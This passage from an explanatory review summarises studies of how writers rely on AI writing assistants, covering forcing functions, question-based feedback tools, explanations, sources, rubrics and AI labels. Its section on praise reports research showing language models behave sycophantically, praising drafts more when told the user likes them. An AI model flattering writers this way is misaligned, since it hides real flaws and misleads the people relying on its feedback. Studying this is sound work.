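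This explanation is only a guess, and it would not resolve everything. The paper gives two p-values, 0.002 and 0.33, for the same comparison between the assumptions question and no question. Correcting for multiple comparisons could not account for such a large gap. Until the researchers correct or explain these figures, the experiment is weak evidence for or against the assumptions question.

### What people thought of the questions

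Ghosh and colleagues also state in their abstract that people found the what-if question more helpful, but the survey results don't clearly show this. People who answered both questions gave the highest helpfulness ratings, and the ratings for the assumptions and what-if questions did not differ significantly. The researchers also interviewed 12 other people who had tried each question separately. Six preferred the assumptions question and four preferred the what-if question.

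The added questions did not significantly raise overall workload. People found the assumptions question less mentally demanding than the two questions together. In the interviews, one person said the what-if question "interrupted my thought process", and another called the assumptions question "more annoying than helpful".

The interviews also suggest how a question about assumptions could help. One person had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. The question prompted this person to return to a particular step and make a specific criticism, that the AI seemed to have assumed it had information missing from the source material.

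The what-if question may be less suited to finding errors, because someone can explain what would happen if a step failed without asking whether the step belongs in the plan. Neither question helps people notice a missing step, because they had to choose from the steps shown. To catch the missing step in the council minutes, they would have needed to think about what the task required.

People who answered the assumptions question were more likely to change their rating of the AI's work than people who were given no question, but the difference was no longer significant after adjustment. A changed rating is also weak evidence of better judgment, since the new rating can be less accurate than the old one.

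### An early experiment with AI-written answers

The plan questions came after people had seen the draft. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) had tested a stricter design, in which people wrote their own version before seeing the AI's text. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because the AI text came from versions of Flan-T5-XXL, which is far weaker than current models. But it shows some ways writing differs from choosing an answer.

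The participants were 34 employees of IBM, where most of the researchers worked. Each wrote replies to eight questions for the human resources department, on subjects such as vacation and hotel bookings. For each question, they had a company document and an AI-written reply they could use or edit. Four of the AI replies were false.

Each person had one forcing function, which was active for half of the tasks. Some had to write their own reply before seeing the AI's, and others had to read the company document first. A third group saw the AI's reply immediately, with colored highlighting on the parts of the document that most resembled it.

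None of these designs significantly reduced the harm associated with false replies, but there was little overreliance to reduce. People used some of the AI's text in 92% of the tasks where it was correct and 13% of those where it was false. They had a document of about 555 words beside the AI's reply and were instructed to check the reply against it. Students in the classroom trial could not check an invented theory as easily. When the evidence is short and close at hand, people may catch most errors without being forced to think first.

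The replies were still worse on the tasks with false AI text, averaging 4.3 out of 6 compared with 5.8 on the other tasks. Ashktorab and colleagues attribute this to the false text. But the same four questions always came with false replies, and those questions may have been harder. For one of them, about the length of maternity leave, the correct reply was that the employee would have to ask a manager.

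Some people's responses fell between accepting and rejecting the AI's text. Asked whether a corporate credit card could be used to book a hotel for personal travel, the AI wrongly said yes. One participant kept that answer but added the correct policy, which was to use a personal card, so the reply contradicted itself. A writer revising a draft could similarly accept a false claim and add a true one beside it, and a log of accepted suggestions would not show whether the writer had noticed the conflict.

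Writing first did not always protect people either. One participant first answered that they did not have the information, but after seeing the AI's false answer, they replaced their own with a reworded version of it. The British adults who edited AI versions of their political opinions had also written their own paragraphs first, and most preferred the AI's.

Ashktorab and colleagues also warn of a possible rebound. On tasks with their forcing function switched off, people who otherwise had to write first used the AI's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% for the highlighting group. The researchers suggest that people were making up for the earlier effort, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09) and may be due to chance. If the effect is real, an editor that requires thought about some suggestions could make writers more passive about the rest.

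### When forced thought helps

Forced thought is most likely to help when people know enough to find the error but would not otherwise look for it. The meal experiment fits this case, since people working alone found the right ingredient about half the time on questions the AI got wrong. Similarly, a student who knows their hypothesis can notice that a suggested paragraph contradicts it.

The writer also needs enough time. Su and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhi and colleagues in which early access to a language model supported critical thinking under time pressure but could impair it when people had plenty of time. A locked assistant might therefore suit a student starting an essay two weeks before the deadline better than one finishing it the night it is due.

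A forcing function becomes a formality when people can complete it without doing the thinking it is meant to prompt. A writer can spend a 30-second wait looking at another website. The rule in *Who Thinks First?* is harder to satisfy without thinking, but a student who has learned it could quickly type two sentences giving a position and a reason without believing either. In the plan experiment, GPT-4o wrote the list of possible assumptions, so people could choose one without working anything out.

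There is some evidence that people don't always do the minimum. Those who had to examine the assumptions behind one step of the plan examined several on average. But they were in a paid study that offered a bonus for good feedback. All four experiments also lasted about an hour or less, which gave people little time to learn shortcuts. Some students in the classroom trial gave short, repeated reasons, which suggests that shortcuts can appear even within one session.

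### Whether writers would tolerate it

People in *Who Thinks First?* reported more effort without significantly more frustration or disruption, which is fairly encouraging. But participants in an experiment have agreed to finish it, and they usually can't switch to another tool. Su and colleagues blocked copying and pasting between their editor and other windows to discourage people from using outside chatbots. Ordinary writers whose assistant is locked can open another one in a few seconds.

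Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, is pessimistic about consumer products. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, Riva argues that users "typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands", even when those demands improve their decisions. Riva expects more patience from professionals in fields such as medicine and law, where mistakes are costly. This is an expert's opinion, not a measurement, but it fits companies' incentives, since a company that makes its assistant slower to use risks losing customers to one that doesn't. A university could more easily require such a tool, though it would still have to stop students from using others.

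People might accept forcing more readily if it were rare. Buçinca and colleagues propose using it only where it is likely to improve the decision, and Ashktorab and colleagues recommend it for cases where the AI is not highly confident. If each wait lasted 30 seconds, requiring one before only two of eight suggestions, instead of all eight, would cut the time added to a revision from four minutes to one.

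It is hard to choose which two. A model can be confident about an invented reference, so a rule based on confidence would let some of the worst suggestions through. An editor could instead require writers to think whenever a suggestion adds a source or changes a claim, but not when it corrects spelling. That rule would be easy to explain to writers, but none of these experiments tested one like it.

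Another option is to adapt to the person. Communications of the ACM describes a system from Buçinca's group at Harvard that uses test questions to estimate how heavily someone relies on AI, then intervenes more for those who rely on it most. This would spare careful writers some unnecessary steps, but it would give the most work to the people who are probably least willing to do it and most likely to switch to a tool that doesn't require it.

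## Feedback given as questions instead of corrections

Forcing functions delay the AI's text, but writers can still accept it unread once it appears. An assistant can avoid this by asking about a weak passage or giving a hint, without ever supplying replacement wording. The writer then works out what to change. Researchers often call this Socratic feedback, after the method of teaching through questions that lead people to examine their own reasoning.

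Suppose a student's proposal contains this sentence: "Students who came to the review sessions scored higher on the exam, so the sessions improved their scores." The reasoning is faulty because the students who came may have been better prepared to begin with. An assistant could respond in three ways:

| Response | What the student sees | What the student still has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrite | "Students who came to the review sessions scored higher on the exam, but they may already have been better prepared." | Accept or reject it |
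| Flagged error with an explanation | "This treats a correlation as a cause. Better-prepared students may have been more likely to come." | Judge the explanation and write a new sentence |
| Question | "How might the students who came have differed from those who didn't?" | Find the problem, judge whether it matters and write a new sentence |

If the feedback is a rewrite, a student can accept it without reading it. If it flags and explains an error, the student could still paste part of the explanation into the draft. A question gives the student nothing worth pasting. *Prober.ai* (2026), which describes another question-based tool, argues that questions make writers generate ideas, while statements only require them to evaluate someone else's.

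Some questions reveal more of the answer than others. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) distinguishes open questions, which leave the student a problem to think through, from closed questions, which imply a judgment or an expected answer. "Doesn't this confuse correlation with cause?" is a closed question, and it reveals almost as much as flagging the error would.

Writers can't passively accept a question as they can a correction, but they can ignore it, which takes even less effort. Ignoring feedback is already common. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) cites logs from more than 14,000 students, about half of whom made no revision after receiving AI feedback. Questions may therefore reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

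### Writor

In *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought*, Liu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) modeled an assistant called Writor on university writing centers, where students discuss their drafts with a tutor. American writing centers emerged around the 1940s, mainly to clean up papers before students submitted them. About forty years later, they began to focus on helping students become better writers instead.

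The researchers interviewed ten tutors from three American universities, and several described ways to avoid writing for the student. One never offers more than four words in a row, because students who hear a good sentence want to use it. Two sometimes ask students to close their laptops and explain their ideas aloud. Eight share their reactions as readers, such as where they wanted to know more.

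From the interviews and earlier research, Liu and colleagues drew seven guidelines for AI tools:

- Show empathy and build confidence.
- Avoid direct corrections.
- Use examples and analogies.
- Respond as a reader.
- Fit the feedback to the writer's goals.
- Invite dialogue.
- Let the writer say what kind of help they want.

Writor first asks about the task, the likely readers and what the writer hopes to improve. It suggests five goals, and the writer chooses among them or adds others. Once the writer has entered the essay, a language model picks topics that fit the goals, such as the thesis, and finds relevant sentences. For each one, it chooses a type of feedback, such as an analogy or a reader's reaction, and writes a comment that ends with a question. The writer starts with at most five of these critiques and a few comments on what works well.

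The writer can discuss each critique in a small chat. A "Find Example" button searches the writer's own essay for a passage that already does what the critique recommends. If there isn't one, Writor gives an example on a different topic. A student who struggles with transitions can therefore see how one works without getting a sentence to paste in.

Language models don't always follow instructions to withhold text. Liu and colleagues checked 60 critiques and found two that contained wording a writer could use. Thirty writing instructors, tutors and AI researchers then tried the tool, and 21 of the 25 who answered a question about copyable text said they never received any. In the other four people's chats, 5 of 94 exchanges contained some.

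These experts rated Writor's overall helpfulness at 3 out of 5 on average. They generally considered its feedback better than that of other AI tools but worse than a tutor's or instructor's, although they did not compare feedback on the same draft. Some comments felt more directive than the researchers intended. One tutor said of a specific comment on a highlighted sentence, "I would feel pressured to do that". Many experts recognized their own methods in Writor, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether it helps students revise.

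### Critical Inker

Hugenroth, Danry and Maes (2026), in *Critical Inker*, present a tool that looks for gaps in the logic of an argumentative essay. It gives no feedback while the person is writing. When the writer asks for an analysis, the tool works in four steps:

1. A language model identifies the essay's claims and premises, which are the statements that support the claims. It quotes the writer's words so that the tool can find them in the text.
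2. It records which premises support which claims, and whether each premise is a reason by itself or only works in combination with another.
3. It checks each link separately by asking whether the premise, if true, would support the claim. It must write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict.
4. A chatbot asks the writer about one faulty link at a time.

In the sentence about review sessions, the premise is that the students who attended scored higher, and the claim is that the sessions improved their scores. The premise could be true and the claim false, so the link between them should fail the check. The chatbot might then ask how the higher scores show that the sessions worked, but it is instructed not to reveal the answer.

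Once the student says that those who came may have been better prepared, Critical Inker attaches a comment to the sentence as a reminder of the change the student wants to make. The student still has to write the revision.

The check assumes that every premise is true, so it would not catch an invented study that would support the claim if it were real.

Hugenroth and colleagues tested the first steps on 100 essays in which people had already marked the claims and premises. The links the model found overlapped 91.2% with the ones people had marked. In a separate test, the model judged whether one statement supports another and was right 87% of the time. The 100 sentence pairs in that test came from a general language dataset, so the model may do better or worse on arguments in real essays.

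In a pilot with seven people, four used the chatbot and three used a version that marked logical errors in the text and explained them. One chatbot user said it "let me think for myself instead of just writing it for me". The pilot shows that the design is feasible, but provides no evidence that it affects people's reasoning or writing.

### A semester-long trial of directive and metacognitive feedback

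The best evidence on whether students act on AI questions comes from a course in design and programming, not writing. *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?* (Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues, 2025) reports a 12-week randomized trial with 329 university students. As part of their coursework, the students created study materials for one another, such as multiple-choice questions and explanatory notes. They received AI feedback on each piece and could revise their work before submitting it.

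Each student received one of three types of feedback throughout the semester. Directive feedback described what was wrong and how to fix it. Metacognitive feedback used questions and prompts to make students reflect on their own work. Hybrid feedback combined the two.

The researchers illustrate the difference with a multiple-choice question about CSS media queries, which adapt a web page to different screens. The directive feedback gave new wording: "How do CSS media queries contribute to responsive web design?" The metacognitive feedback was a question about the wording: "Could slight rewording enhance clarity for those unfamiliar with media queries?"

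| | Directive | Metacognitive | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length of suggestions (words) | 83 | 97 | 134 |
| Materials revised after feedback | 21.1% | 12.1% | 27.5% |
| Time from feedback to submission (seconds) | 108 | 87 | 98 |
| Student's confidence in the work (1–5) | 3.63 | 3.25 | 3.55 |
| Quality of the submitted work (0–5) | 3.62 | 3.72 | 3.75 |

Students who received only reflective prompts revised significantly less often than students who received directive or hybrid feedback. The directive and hybrid groups did not differ significantly in how often they revised, and no groups differed significantly in time, confidence or quality.

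Going by the percentages in a study by Alsaiari and colleagues, students revised 1.7 times as often with directive feedback as with metacognitive feedback. Alsaiari and colleagues write that students with directive feedback were nearly three times as likely to revise, but that figure is an odds ratio from their statistical model.

More revision isn't necessarily better. The directive feedback included wording that students could copy, and the researchers counted any edit as a revision, however small, so some of those revisions may have been passive acceptance. The researchers also suggest that many students in the metacognitive group thought about the questions and chose not to change their work. That is possible, but the only evidence is that these students took about as long to submit as the others, which doesn't show how they spent the time.

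The similar quality scores don't establish that questions work as well as corrections. Students in all three groups left most of the materials unchanged, and the revision rates differed by at most about 15 percentage points. Even if every revision had improved the work by half a point, the groups' average scores would have differed by less than a tenth of a point. Much of the work was also already good, with a median score of 4.3 out of 5.

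Hybrid feedback, which combined questions with clear instructions, had more encouraging results. Students who received it revised at least as often as those who received only instructions. But the hybrid suggestions were also about 50 words longer than the directive ones, so the added length, rather than the questions, may explain the result.

### Trials of Socratic feedback on essays

Favero and colleagues ran a more direct test with 65 secondary school students in Switzerland. Students wrote an essay on whether AI changes what it means to learn, then revised it with one of two chatbots. The Socratic chatbot, MAIKE, analyzed the essay's argument, generated eight questions about its weaknesses and chose one to start with. It first discussed the idea with the student, then helped them plan a revision. The other chatbot had general tutoring instructions and did no such analysis. The researchers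 instructed both chatbots not to provide answers or essay text.

Essay scores improved for 12 of 30 students with MAIKE (40%) and 13 of 32 with the other chatbot (41%). Three students' scores fell with the other chatbot, and none fell with MAIKE. But 34% of students with the other chatbot improved the logic of their essays, compared with 17% with MAIKE. The groups were small and the scoring was coarse, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

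Students using MAIKE did talk more about their arguments. Of their messages, 56% were about ideas, compared with 44% for the other group, whose messages were more often about wording or requests for feedback. When the researchers compared individual students, the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.087).

Students using MAIKE who more often made a substantive edit after discussing ideas tended to improve more (correlation 0.49). This may mean that questions help only when students use their answers in the draft. The correlation may also be due to chance, since the researchers examined thirteen such measures, or stronger students may be more likely both to make such edits and to improve.

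Neither chatbot supplied corrections, so the trial doesn't show whether questions work better than corrections. It suggests that carefully chosen questions may add little to essay quality compared with a general tutor that also refuses to write the essay.

Two studies of English learners found larger benefits. *Non-Generative AI Socratic Support in EFL Argumentative Writing* (Wang, 2026) compared a question-only assistant with ordinary peer and teacher feedback over eight weeks, among 103 first-year students at a university in Taiwan. Students with the assistant improved more in their use of evidence and their responses to counterarguments, but not in how they stated their position. Only three classes took part, two with the assistant and one without, so differences between the classes could explain some of the result.

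In *AI-Supported Socratic Dialogue Agents vs. Generic AI Chatbots*, Namaziandost and Teng (2026) randomly assigned 90 learners in Iran to a Socratic chatbot, a generic chatbot or no AI. The Socratic group gained the most in argumentation and critical thinking. Because one comparison group also used AI, this result supports Socratic questioning more directly than a comparison with only a no-AI group would.

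### When the AI asks the wrong question

A tool that misreads a draft will ask about problems that aren't there. One of the four people who used Critical Inker's chatbot said it "asked a question which was answered in the subsequent sentences".

Even a fairly accurate tool could often question sound reasoning, because most links in a reasonable essay are sound. Suppose that 20 of 100 links are faulty and that the tool misjudges 13% of each kind. It would then question about 17 faulty links and 10 sound ones, so more than a third of its questions would be about sound links.

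If an assistant explains what it thinks is wrong with a sentence, the writer can see that it has misread the sentence, but a question may hide the misreading. Favero and colleagues acknowledge that students using MAIKE cannot tell whether a question rests on a wrong diagnosis. Some students may therefore distrust the tool, while others may weaken a good argument because they assume there must be a reason for the question.

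A misdirected question probably does less damage than a bad rewrite, though. A student who accepts a rewrite can add a nonexistent study to the proposal with one click. A misdirected question usually wastes only some time, and answering it may help. The Critical Inker user who complained also said that arguing with the AI "encouraged me to flesh out my point a little more".

Wang avoided many of these errors by having a teacher script the questions in advance, but scripted questions can't fit a particular essay as closely. Better models should also misread less often than the small one behind MAIKE.

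None of these trials measured how well students tell good questions from bad ones. Researchers could adapt the planted-error method by including some questions that deliberately misread the draft, then compare how often students revise in response to good questions and to the planted ones.

### Writers who need the answer

Working through questions takes time. Part of the delay in MAIKE was technical, because it produced each reply in several steps. Its median response time was 18.3 seconds, compared with 4.1 seconds for the other chatbot. At about 16 replies per student, that adds roughly four minutes of waiting to an hour-long session. Faster models could remove most of this wait, but the writer would still have to think of an answer and write the revision.

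Students don't seem to mind much when feedback comes as questions. The two groups in the Swiss trial rated their experience similarly, although the trial was too small to rule out a modest difference. In a focus group run by Nahar (2025), 14 business students found a Socratic chatbot useful and engaging but still preferred feedback from a tutor. As with locked assistants, these students had less opportunity than ordinary writers to switch to a tool that would fix the draft for them.

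A harder problem is that some writers can't answer the question. Most students could think of a reason why those who came to a review session might differ from those who didn't, but someone writing in a second language may be unable to answer "Is this the right preposition?" because they can't work out the convention by reasoning. For these errors, a correction with a short explanation is probably more useful. Similarly, Critical Inker adds its reminder only after the writer has identified the problem, so a writer who can't identify it may get the least help where the argument is weakest.

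Some evidence suggests that less skilled students don't always need direct answers. *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education* (Ates, 2026) studied 1,176 science students, some of whom had to evaluate their own drafts before seeing the AI's critique. On a later task without AI, they did better than students who had received the critique immediately. In an exploratory analysis, immediate critique was a greater disadvantage for students who were initially less skilled at using feedback. However, all of these students eventually received the critique, so the result supports making students think first, but it doesn't support withholding the answer.

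An assistant could begin with a question, offer a hint if the writer is stuck and explain the problem only on request. MAIKE has a button that rephrases a question in simpler terms, but the tool never gives the answer. Adding an explanation would help writers who don't know enough to answer the question, but others might click straight through to it. A trial could test this by comparing how often students ask for the explanation for problems they could have found themselves and for problems they could not.

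## Explanations, sources, labels and praise

The designs covered so far mostly change what writers must do before they can use a suggestion. A writing tool can also change the information around the suggestion, such as the reasons for it, its sources, who wrote the text and how much the assistant praises the draft. An explanation gives writers reasoning they can check, but it can also persuade them to accept the suggestion without checking it. In the classroom trial by Tao and colleagues, some students accepted flawed advice and repeated the AI's reason for it.

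### Explanations that persuade

Many researchers expected explanations to expose an AI's mistakes, since a bad argument should be easier to reject than a bare answer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this with 1,626 people in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. They saw a recommended answer and a confidence level from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was usually highlighting on the words that most influenced the AI, and for logic questions it was a short argument written by a person.

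Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

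Highlighting the text that influenced an AI can mislead people even when the highlights are accurate. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, someone who sees the praise highlighted may stop reading before the complaint.

Explanations had seemed more helpful in earlier experiments, but Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people working with the AI 75%. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they don't understand the explanation at all.

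Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people did about 5% better when they saw highlighted words than when they saw only its confidence. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and they learned after each answer whether it was correct, so they may have come to trust the AI less. Writers rarely get such quick feedback on the suggestions they accept.

People's opinions of the explanations were also a poor guide to how much the explanations helped. On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw the best explanations, which a person had written, called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. But the participants who saw the explanations were not significantly more accurate.

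### When checking costs less than trusting

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. If reading an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, it gives them little reason to check. A simplified version of the argument is that checking is worthwhile when:

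**Chance of a flaw × harm from the flaw > cost of checking**

Suppose an assistant suggests adding a study to a student's proposal, one in ten such studies doesn't exist, and the student would lose an hour later by including a fake one. A check that always catches fakes would then save six minutes on average. If searching for the study takes ten minutes, the student is better off accepting the suggestion unchecked. A paragraph explaining why the study is relevant doesn't change this, because the student would still have to search. A link that cuts the search to two minutes would make checking worthwhile. Even the ten-minute search would be worthwhile for a thesis if including a fake study meant losing five hours.

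Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument in five experiments with 731 people in total. Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the AI's chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Solving a maze that size is slow, but checking whether a colored line crosses a wall is fairly quick. The researchers' theory had predicted a benefit in medium mazes too.

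The form of the explanation also mattered. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information as the highlighted path, but people had to trace them through the maze themselves. They did not reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

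These results support the cost-benefit argument, but the mazes were unusually favorable to explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible error that anyone could recognize. An AI's explanation of why an invented study supports a student's hypothesis may be coherent and contain no such visible error.

### Sources and contradictions

Language models explain their answers by default, and some also provide links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 initial tasks, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of those 13.

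Checking sources seemed to help. Across these tasks and a second round, participants reached the right answer 11 times even though ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked its sources. On a question about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. A participant who had first accepted its answer found the error by looking at the sources. However, participants who checked sources still accepted a wrong answer 4 times.

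The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 people, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from an AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were correct, and some included an explanation, clickable sources or both. Each person saw all eight combinations of correctness, explanation and sources. The researchers had prepared the answers in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, and they asked participants not to search the web.

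| Added to the answer | Agreement when the AI was right | Agreement when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Sources | Rose, but less than with an explanation | Fell |

Sources helped people tell the AI's correct answers from its incorrect ones, while explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Both made people more confident in their answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, so confidence is a poor sign that someone has used the sources to check the AI's answer.

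Contradictions also reduced overreliance. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people agreed with those answers less often than with wrong answers that had a consistent explanation or none. In the think-aloud sessions, ChatGPT once wrote that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and also that each city had hosted twice. The contradictions arose naturally and appeared in only three explanations, so differences between the questions may account for part of the result. Kim and colleagues suggest that an interface could point out such inconsistencies. This would resemble the maze path that turned blue, but it would miss errors in consistent explanations.

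An explanation may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes explanations that people find plausible from those that reflect the model's actual decision process. A writer can often judge a suggestion without knowing how the model produced it. But if an assistant recommends a study and explains that it fits the hypothesis, the explanation is not evidence that the assistant consulted the study.

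These findings support putting a link beside each factual claim that a revision suggestion adds. In the think-aloud sessions, people sensibly became less confident when links were broken or led to irrelevant pages. However, the questions in the experiment had short factual answers. Checking that a 30-page article supports a sentence takes longer than looking up Brazil's share of South America's population.

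### Feedback tied to a rubric

Sources don't help much with advice about organization or style. A writer can judge such advice more easily if they know what standard the assistant is applying. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, built a tool around a rubric, a table of criteria with descriptions of what writing looks like at each level of quality. An AI scores the draft on each criterion, and the writer can ask three kinds of question by clicking on the table:

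- Why did the draft receive this level?
- Why didn't it receive a higher one?
- How could it reach a particular level?

In response to the third question, the tool proposes changes in the draft, each with a reason and its own accept and reject buttons.

The researchers randomly assigned 48 university students to three groups. One group received an overall score and a general comment. Another saw the rubric and the score for each criterion, but could not click for explanations. Both groups could ask for revisions in a chat window. The third group used the full tool. Students revised two essays of about 200 words with their assigned feedback. Before and after this, they revised one essay without AI. They had not written any of the essays.

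| Average | General comment | Rubric with scores | Full tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from AI-assisted revision, general AI grader | 16.1 | 19.2 | 26.7 |
| Gain from AI-assisted revision, rubric-based AI grader | 16.2 | 23.8 | 30.8 |
| Increase in unaided gain after using the feedback | 4.2 | 6.3 | 9.7 |
| Helpfulness (−3 to 3) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The first three rows use a 100-point scale, and the third uses the rubric-based grader. The full tool beat the general comment on every measure in the table. In AI-assisted revision, its advantage over the plain rubric was statistically significant only with the general grader.

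These gains don't show that students chose well among the proposed changes. The AI wrote many of the improvements, so a student could have raised their score by accepting everything. The rubric-based grader also applied the standard the tool was coaching students to meet. Two experienced tutors scored half of the essays, and their total scores agreed closely with the grader's (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). This makes the AI scores more credible, but the comparison between the three groups still relies on the AI scores.

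The third row shows how much more students improved an essay on their own after using the feedback than before. This unaided result is better evidence that they learned something, because they had no AI changes to accept. But the last essay came in the same hour-long session, and students who had studied the rubric knew what the grader would reward.

Students did not feel significantly more in control with the full tool, although Bai and colleagues describe it as more controllable in their introduction. Control also did not differ significantly in a separate experiment on creating rubrics. All three groups could review tracked changes one by one, which may have been enough to make them feel in control.

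The experiment tested whether writers benefit from seeing the rubric the assistant uses. The rubric was an established one, so the experiment didn't test whether writers benefit from creating their own. That would fit critical engagement better, because writers would judge suggestions against aims they had chosen. Six people tried this in a smaller study. One noticed that the AI was correcting grammar under "Organization" and decided to narrow that criterion. Another felt overwhelmed by assessing the rubric and the essay at the same time.

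No rubric can establish that a claim is true, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that checking facts would require external information. A paragraph based on a nonexistent study could therefore get a high score for content, and an explanation of the score might make the study seem more credible.

### Labels that name the source

Some people argue that AI-generated text should carry a label so that readers and editors will examine it more closely. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested how a label affects editing. In the study, 297 people with a background in computer science each edited three research abstracts. Some edited the published, human-written abstracts, and others edited versions by GPT-4o. Half of each group knew the source.

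Participants had extracts from the paper beside the abstract, so they could check its claims. They earned an extra $15 if reviewers accepted an abstract chosen at random from their three. Three reviewers compared each edited abstract with the published one, without knowing who had written the starting text, and decided by majority vote whether to accept the edited version.

| Starting text | Average edit (characters) | Accepted by reviewers |
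| --- | --- | --- |
| Human, source unknown | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human, source known | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI, source unknown | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI, source known | 211 | 77.3% |

When participants didn't know an abstract's source, they changed the AI abstracts less than the human ones. They also rated the AI abstracts as more readable, and people who found an abstract readable tended to change it less. Participants with doctorates, however, edited the AI text more heavily. They may have noticed weaknesses that less experienced writers overlooked, though larger edits are not necessarily better.

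People edited AI-written abstracts slightly less when they knew an AI had written them, but the difference was not statistically significant. They made significantly smaller edits to human-written abstracts when they knew a person had written them. Hazra and colleagues interpret this as a social response, which seems plausible because many people hesitate to rewrite a colleague's work.

People who were willing to use AI for this kind of writing made smaller edits to AI text when they knew that AI had written it. A label may therefore reassure the people most likely to use an assistant.

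Acceptance of the AI abstracts was about seven percentage points higher when participants knew the source. This difference was not quite significant (p = 0.081) and may be due to chance. The researchers suggest that knowing the source led people to edit more effectively. The amount of editing can't explain the increase, because more editing generally went with a higher chance of acceptance, and people who knew the source edited less on average. Better-chosen edits could explain it, but this needs a more direct test.

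The researchers planted no errors, so the experiment cannot show whether labels help people catch false claims. It does suggest that a label alone, which doesn't identify which sentences to doubt, won't prompt much extra revision. This fits the failure of general warnings in the autocomplete experiments.

### Praise

An assistant's feedback also affects writers' opinions of their drafts. Language models tend toward sycophancy, agreeing with users or flattering them even when criticism would be more useful. Too much praise could cause omission errors, because a writer who is told that a paragraph is strong has less reason to look for its flaws.

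Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one OpenAI model. They told one to put accuracy before agreement, one to be supportive and criticize gently, and one to agree with the user even if that made it less accurate. The fourth had no added instructions about its manner.

The version without added instructions was already quite sycophantic. In automated tests, the researchers compared its feedback on the same work with and without a statement that the user really liked it. When one response was more positive than the other, the more positive one was the response to the prompt with the statement in 95% of cases, compared with 65% for the accuracy-first version. Telling the model that the user had written the work also tended to make its feedback more positive.

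To see how this affected revision, Naveed and Fain had 198 people write two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbors. Participants wrote a draft alone, asked their assigned assistant for feedback at least twice and submitted a revised version. The assistants could comment on the email but not rewrite it. An AI grader then scored the drafts from 0 to 5 without knowing which assistant had given the feedback.

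| | Accuracy first | No added instructions | Gentle | Strongly agreeable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words added in revision | 14.7 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Gain in score | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

People added significantly more words with the accuracy-first assistant than with the gentle one, a difference of about eight words. But neither the overall extent of editing nor the quality of the final emails differed significantly across the four groups. Any difference in quality from the ordinary version is unlikely to exceed about 0.2 points, so flattery did little harm here.

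The researchers did not record which suggestions people took. Someone who adds more words may have followed more of the advice or just answered it at greater length, so the experiment provides little evidence about uptake.

Short complaint emails may also be too easy to write for flattery to matter much. Most people know what to write when a shop sends the wrong headphones, and even an agreeable assistant can suggest adding the order number. A student whose proposal rests on faulty reasoning has more to lose if the assistant praises the argument.

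A separate study measured approval by having 200 people discuss policy questions with the same four versions. On five-point scales, they rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 on average for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly agreeable one. They were also less satisfied with it than with the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary version. The two flattering versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already flattering.

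The accuracy-first version disagreed more, but it may also have sounded colder, and the researchers did not vary these separately, so it is unclear what people disliked. If tone was the problem, an assistant could keep its criticisms and express them more warmly. If people dislike disagreement itself, companies that tune assistants to user ratings will have a reason to make them worse critics. People might also react differently to criticism of an email than to criticism of their political views.

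### What people question in real conversations

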